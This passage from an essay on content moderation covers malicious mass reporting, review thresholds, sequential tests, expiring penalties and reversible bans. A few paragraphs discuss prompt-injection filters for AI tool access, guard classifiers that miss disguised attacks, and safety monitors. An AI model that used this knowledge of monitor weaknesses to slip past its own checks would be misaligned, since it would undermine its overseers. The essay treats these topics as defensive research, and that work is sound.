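An attacker can also turn enforcement against an innocent person. The simplest example is a website that locks an account after several wrong passwords. The lock stops someone from guessing the password, but it also lets a stranger keep the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. *CompChall* (2011) describes this weakness and cites an estimate that each call from a locked-out customer costs the company more than $25. Counting failed logins more accurately would not prevent this, because the lock is working as its designers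 intended.

On social networks, the usual way to cause false positives on purpose is mass reporting, a coordinated campaign of false reports. Meta (2021) said it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. The people behind it filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Meta (2022) said it had removed another such network in Indonesia.

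Twitter had a similar problem after November 30, 2021, when it began letting people request the removal of photographs posted without their consent. Human Rights First (2021) found that leaders of an American neo-Nazi party had listed 48 accounts of journalists, anti-racist activists and extremism researchers, and told followers to flood Twitter with complaints about them. According to Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy*, Twitter mistakenly suspended 12 journalists and researchers after a wave of malicious reports, then began reversing the bans.

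If all 12 were on that list, the campaign got a quarter of its targets suspended. Twitter's average false-positive rate could have stayed tiny, because the attackers chose whom the errors would affect. The case also shows that human involvement isn't always enough, since a spokesperson quoted by Good Morning America blamed errors by Twitter's enforcement teams.

Copyright complaints can serve the same purpose. In December 2021 Twitter suspended 268 accounts that had used them against Tanzanian activists, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The New Copyright Trolls*. The digital rights group Access Now had noticed the campaign 14 months earlier. Many of the supposedly African account holders had previously posed as Russians. Losing an account harmed activists more than attackers, who could easily change identities, because activists also lost an audience that knew them by name.

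Nobody knows how common these campaigns are. Meta's *Security* gives a total of more than 200 hostile networks that the company has reported taking down since 2017, but that figure combines mass reporting with espionage and covert influence operations. It leaves out campaigns that Meta never detected, including those that worked so well that the bans looked justified.

Cases of planted material are harder to document. Hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts and may have posted the material that led Meta to delete the accounts, but their motive is unknown. If one forbidden image closes an account permanently, a hacker needs only a few minutes of access to get it closed. AI agents have a related weakness, because text from a web page that someone else wrote can be flagged and lock the session.

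Whether such an attack is worthwhile depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose a campaign costs $100 and has a one-in-five chance of getting the target restricted, and each day the target is absent is worth $20 to the attacker. Each day of restriction then adds $4 to the expected benefit, so the campaign breaks even if the restriction lasts 25 days.

| Length of restriction | Expected benefit at 20% success | Expected benefit at 2% success |
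|---|---|---|
| One day | $4 | $0.40 |
| 30 days | $120 | $12 |
| One year | $1,460 | $146 |

At the higher success rate, the campaign pays for itself if the restriction lasts more than 25 days. A fully automatic rule helps the attacker because nobody asks why so many complaints have arrived at once, and a method that works on one target will probably work on the next. Careful human review might cut the success rate to 2%, which would make the 30-day suspension a bad investment for the attacker but leave the year-long ban a good one. A short restriction can still be worth causing when timing matters, such as the day before an election.

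Complaints from a coordinated group also provide much less evidence than their number suggests because, like repeated flags from one classifier, they aren't independent. A thousand people following the same instruction tell the platform little more than one of them would. Punishing people who file false reports helps only if they can't easily replace their accounts.

A platform can't ignore sudden waves of complaints, though, because a real threat may also prompt hundreds of people to report it at once. The journalist whom Meta left exposed to threats got help only because she kept complaining to employees she knew.

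## Designs that make enforcement easier to undo

A restriction that ends after a day does less harm to an innocent person and gives a malicious reporter little reason to cause it. An operator can get much of this benefit without a better classifier, by changing what a flag triggers and making it easier for staff to reverse. Each of these changes has drawbacks, and some work much better for spam than for threats to someone's life.

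### Two thresholds with review in between

An operator can act automatically on cases with the highest scores, take no action on those with the lowest, and send the rest to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out when to withhold an automatic decision. In the version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the operator refers a case when referral has a lower expected loss than any automatic decision.

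Let C_FP again be the cost of a wrongful restriction, C_FN the cost of a miss, and R the cost of a review that always reaches the right answer. The operator should then

- leave the case alone if p < R / C_FN
- restrict if p > 1 − R / C_FP
- send it to review if p lies in between.

If the loss from a wrongful ban is 90, from a miss 10 and from a review 1, reviewers should see every case scoring between 0.10 and about 0.99. If the loss from a review is 5, the range narrows to 0.50–0.94. At 9, the range disappears, leaving a single threshold of 0.90.

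The width of the band determines how many reviewers the operator needs. Suppose a calibrated classifier produces these scores in one day.

| Score | Cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 4,000 | 3,980 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12,000 | 4,000 |

The service bans everyone above the band automatically, and each reviewer judges 200 cases a day without error.

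| Band sent to review | Reviewers needed | Innocent accounts banned | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ban everyone from 0.8 up) | 0 | 320 | 6,680 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 15 | 20 | 6,680 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 35 | 20 | 9,280 |
| 0.2 to 0.99 | 95 | 20 | 13,280 |

The first 15 reviewers prevent 300 wrongful bans a day. The next 20 prevent no more wrongful bans but catch 130 more violations each, and the last 60 catch about 67 each. If reviewers wrongly upheld a fifth of the mistaken flags with scores between 0.8 and 0.99, the service would ban 80 innocent people a day instead of 20.

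A review band that sends staff more cases than they can handle creates a queue. If 15 reviewers receive the 7,000 cases a day that score between 0.5 and 0.99, the backlog grows by 4,000 a day and reaches 40 days' work after a month. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models this congestion and proposes an algorithm that weighs wrong decisions against the harm from unreviewed posts and the delay in the queue. The operator also needs a default for cases that nobody reviews. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), a study of a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggests that low-risk edits could take effect automatically after a waiting period.

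Chow's rule needs true probabilities. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using it when the scores are only estimates, as they always are in enforcement. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* recommends setting a separate threshold for each class instead. A moderation service would do this by tuning its upper and lower limits separately on labelled cases.

The band also misses cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a lightweight classifier that sent uncertain cases to a stronger one. With a narrow band, only 6% of disguised samples reached the stronger classifier, because the lightweight one was confidently wrong about most of the others. A band seven times as wide sent 55%, which greatly improved detection but used far more computing.

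Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, tested their own filter, which checks text on its way to an AI system's tools and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. The filter blocked only 1.5% of harmless requests but referred another 10%. It referred 68.5% of all test traffic, though a live service would refer much less because about 70% of the test items were attacks. Adding a language model as a reviewer cut referrals to 38.6% but raised the share of harmless requests blocked to 4.7%. The model released none of the referred items and blocked 1,492 of them, which removed the chance that a human would correct the filter on those items.

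### Sequential testing

Some violations, such as spamming, leave a trail of evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a way to keep collecting evidence until it is strong enough in either direction. After each observation, the operator updates the likelihood ratio:

L = P(evidence so far | violator) / P(evidence so far | innocent)

The operator chooses α, the acceptable chance of restricting an innocent person, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing a violator. It then applies two stopping bounds:

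- restrict when L ≥ (1 − β) / α
- clear when L ≤ β / (1 − α)

Between the bounds, the system waits for more evidence. If the observations are independent, the actual error rates stay at or very close to the chosen rates.

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of a spammer's messages and 2% of an ordinary user's. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing software agents, gives a formula for yes-or-no observations. Under that formula, each flag multiplies L by 0.30/0.02 = 15, and each clean message multiplies it by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The bounds are 950 and about 0.05 when α is 0.1% and β is 5%.

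| Message | Result | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 15 |
| 2 | Clean | 10.7 |
| 3 | Clean | 7.7 |
| 4 | Flag | 115 |
| 5 | Clean | 82 |
| 6 | Flag | 1,230 |

The operator restricts this account after the sixth message. Nine clean messages in a row would have cleared it.

With an α of 0.1%, a service with ten million accounts would still restrict about 10,000 innocent people. Cutting α to 0.001% raises the upper bound to 95,000, which takes five flags in a row to reach instead of three. If the flags are independent, those two extra flags reduce wrongful restrictions a hundredfold. But α covers only one test, so if an operator starts a new test whenever it clears someone, that person's chance of being wrongly restricted accumulates again.

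Correlated evidence does more damage. If the classifier misreads someone's dialect and flags 30% of their harmless messages, the test can't tell that person from a spammer and will restrict about 95% of people in that position. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that a second judge that repeats all of the first judge's mistakes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its agreement should leave L unchanged.

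Milder correlation has a smaller effect. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) used Wald's test to decide when to stop a debate between several AI models. In a simulation with a 5% limit on false alarms, the false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 6.5% when the correlation between successive scores went from zero to 0.6. In real debates on multiple-choice questions, the scores carried almost no information, and the test reached its limit of eight rounds without a decision on 99.5% of the questions. An operator therefore needs a rule for accounts that stay undecided. Morandi did not test account enforcement, where people may also try to stay between the test's bounds.

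### Penalties that start small and expire

Facebook used to quickly impose long penalties, such as 30 days without posting. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) wrote that these blocks had made it harder to spot patterns of violations and had sometimes let bad actors stay on the platform longer. Bickert announced that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after warnings and explanations, but that terrorism, child exploitation and other serious violations would still bring immediate consequences. The Oversight Board, which had long raised concerns that Meta's penalties could be disproportionate and opaque, welcomed the change.

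According to Bickert, nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. She gives no figure for similar users who received a harsher penalty or none, so this doesn't show that warnings caused the good behaviour.

Meta has also let users erase a first strike, and any restriction that rests on it, by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users did so between January and April 2025. Users can do this once every 12 months, but not for the most severe violations. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* reports that people who erased a strike became less likely to break the same rule again. However, people who choose to take a lesson may already be more willing to follow rules.

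The lesson gives innocent users a way out without having to convince a reviewer, but it can also hide mistakes. More than 35% of the Facebook users who answered a survey during the lesson, roughly 730,000 people in three months, said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Some were surely wrong, but if Meta made a mistake and the user took the lesson instead of appealing, the mistake would not appear in Meta's count of successful appeals.

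In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. Within six months, 38.5% had broken the rules again and 30% had left the community. Editors given longer blocks were more likely to leave but no less likely to reoffend. Editors reoffended much less when a moderator shortened their block, though moderators probably chose people who seemed likely to behave.

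Harsher measures have mixed effects. *The Great Ban* (2024) examined about 17,000 Reddit users after the site closed many toxic communities. It found that 15.6% left and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70%. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) reviews other studies in which bans drove many users away, while a few evaded the bans and carried on. Randomised trials would provide better evidence, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harm, and that malicious users could exploit the experiment.

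Expiry helps people whose restrictions are never lifted on appeal. In the earlier example, the operator never released 10% of wrongly locked accounts, and the locked share approached 100%. If those locks expired after 90 days, the share would settle at about 1%. Expiry also lets offenders return, so penalties usually grow with each new violation.

A restriction can also be narrow, so that someone who sends scam messages can no longer write to strangers but keeps their photographs, purchases and login. Wikipedia stops blocked editors from editing articles but lets them discuss the block on their own page, so they can still appeal. A narrow restriction fails if it covers the wrong feature, as when Instagram stops a user from broadcasting live but the abuse happens elsewhere, or if the offender moves to another feature.

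### Holds and complete restoration

A hold stops the suspected harm while someone checks the case, and the wait can be worthwhile even if the review is mediocre. For the hold to remain reversible, the owner must be able to see the reason, download their data and appeal. The operator must also keep everything that would have to be restored if the appeal succeeded.

An account's data has to be kept until an appeal can be decided. In the EU, that can take about eight months, because users have at least six months to complain and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. The almost eleven months that Google allowed Noah would be long enough, but deletion within weeks would be too early. Restoration also has to cover followers, purchases, strikes and any other service that the hold switched off. An operator can test this by regularly banning and restoring a dummy account and comparing it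 before and after.

Keeping this data costs money and creates a privacy risk, especially if it includes private messages that their senders would rather have deleted. Strict access limits reduce the risk but don't remove it.

The most serious failure is a hold that never ends, as happened on Discord. If the software gives each hold an end date and extends it only when a person confirms the violation, holds will still expire if the review system breaks. Attackers could exploit this by flooding the appeals process to clog it, which TSPA notes that some do. So for severe accusations, a senior employee might be allowed to extend the hold, up to a fixed limit.

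### Reversing everything that rests on a flag

Linked reversal means recording, for every action, which earlier flags it depends on, so that a successful appeal can undo the consequences too.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly adds a photograph to a bank of forbidden images. Software removes 300 copies and gives 300 people a strike. Twelve of them reach the limit and lose their accounts, and the operator closes four other accounts that belong to them. If the records link each of these actions to the one that caused it, withdrawing the photograph restores the posts, cancels the strikes, recounts each person's total and reopens the 16 accounts, though someone who has since earned a strike for another reason may stay banned. The operator also removes the false label from its training data, but the current classifier will keep what it learned from that label until the operator retrains it.

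*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that staff can correct without retraining. For each new item, the system retrieves similar past cases from a library of 40,000. Every case that is similar enough votes for its current label, and if none is, a human decides. When staff correct a past case's label, its vote changes immediately. This corrects future decisions, but an operator would still have to find and undo the old ones.

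Linked reversal can't undo actions outside the operator's records. A company can send a correction to the police or to partners that copied an entry, but it can't make them act on it. Linked records also make a mistaken reversal more harmful, because a reviewer who wrongly clears one genuine abuse image could restore thousands of copies. A second person should therefore approve any large reversal. The argument for linked records is based on failures such as the Colombian cartoon, not on a field trial comparing services with and without them.

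### Limits on the enforcement system

An operator can have a new classifier score live cases for a few weeks before letting it ban anyone, while reviewers check a sample of the accounts it would have banned. This reveals many false positives without harming anyone, but it can't show how people or AI agents will change their behaviour once enforcement starts.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from errors the trial missed. If a faulty update bans 1% of innocent accounts, a service with ten million users would ban about 100,000 of them. If the update first applies to a random 1% of accounts, it would ban about 1,000. The old classifier can keep screening the other accounts in the meantime.

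An operator can set enforcement to pause automatically when too many appeals succeed. Suppose 10% of decided appeals normally succeed, and the operator wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 30%. The system keeps a running number that starts at 1. It multiplies that number by 3 (0.3/0.1) for each successful appeal and by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9) for each failed one, and pauses enforcement if the number reaches 1,000.

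While the true rate stays at or below 10%, the chance that this alarm ever sounds is at most 0.1%. If the rate rises to 30%, the alarm sounds after roughly 50 appeals. Seven successes in a row also trigger it, so an alarm on the cartoon's entry, where 98% of appeals succeeded, would probably have sounded within the first ten. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that a similar alarm keeps its promised false-alarm rate even when events aren't independent, as long as the chance of each event, given all the earlier ones, stays within the normal limit.

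An operator with 10,000 alarms, one for each rule or banked image, should still expect up to ten false ones. Appeals also arrive late, and reviewers who defer to the classifier will keep the alarm from going off. A jump in bans gives an earlier warning, but it may reflect a real wave of spam. If a jump switched enforcement off, spammers could cause one on purpose. A safer response is to replace new bans with short holds until someone finds the cause.

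A stricter limit is an end date for the automation itself, which York and McSherry (2020) called for at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. When that date arrives, a company has to decide again whether to keep a system it introduced in an emergency.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose an operator has n harmless cases, and a candidate threshold would flag k of them. The formula that Schirmer and colleagues use for a target ε reduces to

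(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The operator picks the threshold that flags the most cases while meeting this condition. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next case as if the system would wrongly flag it. With 999 harmless cases and a 1% target, the threshold may flag up to nine of them.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample can still produce a rate above the target. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stronger guarantee, which keeps the rate within the target for, say, 95% of possible samples but usually needs more data.

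Both versions assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. This assumption fails when the population drifts, or when people change their behaviour to evade the classifier or to get someone else flagged. The target is also an average over all harmless cases, so harmless cases in some groups can be flagged at a much higher rate. Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee good precision.

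With too little data, the operator can meet the target only by never restricting anyone. For example, if the target is 0.01% and 999 harmless cases are available, even a threshold that flags none of them gives 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

When the target limits misses instead, the extreme rule is to block everything. A 5% miss target needs at least 19 known violations for calibration, because 1/(19 + 1) is exactly 5%. Ray calibrated on only 17 or 18 at a time, so no model could meet that target without blocking everything. With a sample of that size, a 10% target allows no misses in the sample. The threshold must therefore be low enough to catch the lowest-scoring violation, which helps explain the many false positives at that target.

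For a permanent ban, an operator should limit false positives, because a shortage of data then leads to too few bans. A limit on missed violations suits a mild response, such as sending a request to a weaker model, where acting on too many requests does less harm.

Even a threshold that meets its target can catch very little if the scores are poor. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, monitors kept false alarms within the target on two sets of harmful material. They caught nearly everything in the set that the underlying classifier was specially trained on, but less than 80% of the other. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) extends the method to systems with several stages. Such a system goes live only if every stage passes its own test; otherwise, a fallback takes over. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that the live system gives when no stage is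 confident enough, so someone has to check those separately.

### Objections

Sequential testing and long series of warnings are unsuitable for credible threats, because both require the offender to act again, and that delay can leave victims exposed. An immediate hold avoids this problem, and so does review of the middle band if the operator restricts the account until the review is finished. The account of the Instagram user who threatened the journalist had to be stopped at the first threat, but a hold would have protected her during the review as well as a permanent ban would have.

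Warnings can help professional offenders adapt. If restrictions begin at the seventh violation, a spammer can make six posts from every account without being restricted. Phone verification for an account costs $0.10 in Britain, so each post costs less than two cents. An operator can give new accounts fewer warnings or limit how many people they can reach, though either measure would disadvantage honest newcomers somewhat. Enforcing the rules without notice would avoid tipping off offenders but would probably lose the deterrent effect that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found for visible deletions. Linked records, staged release and alarms on appeals don't have this problem because they give offenders no extra notice.

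Review costs less than it may seem. If a reviewer costs $200 a day, the 15 reviewers in the first example cost $3,000 and prevent 300 wrongful bans, or $10 per ban prevented. Reviewing the 4,000 cases above 0.99 as well would take 20 more reviewers and prevent 20 more wrongful bans, at $200 each. That is still worthwhile if a ban costs an innocent person $500.

Looking at violence and abuse all day can damage reviewers' mental health, and that harm is harder to justify with a calculation. Software can reduce the exposure by grouping copies so that one verdict covers them all, as TSPA suggests, and by blurring images until a reviewer needs the detail. Expiry and staged release need little or no extra viewing, but holds need more unless the operator lets the minor ones lapse.

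Some material, such as images of child abuse, justifies removal before a careful review. But the operator doesn't have to delete the account the image came from. It can remove the image, make any report the law requires and suspend the account while keeping the owner's other files. If Google had done this with Mark's account, it could have returned his family photographs when the police cleared him.
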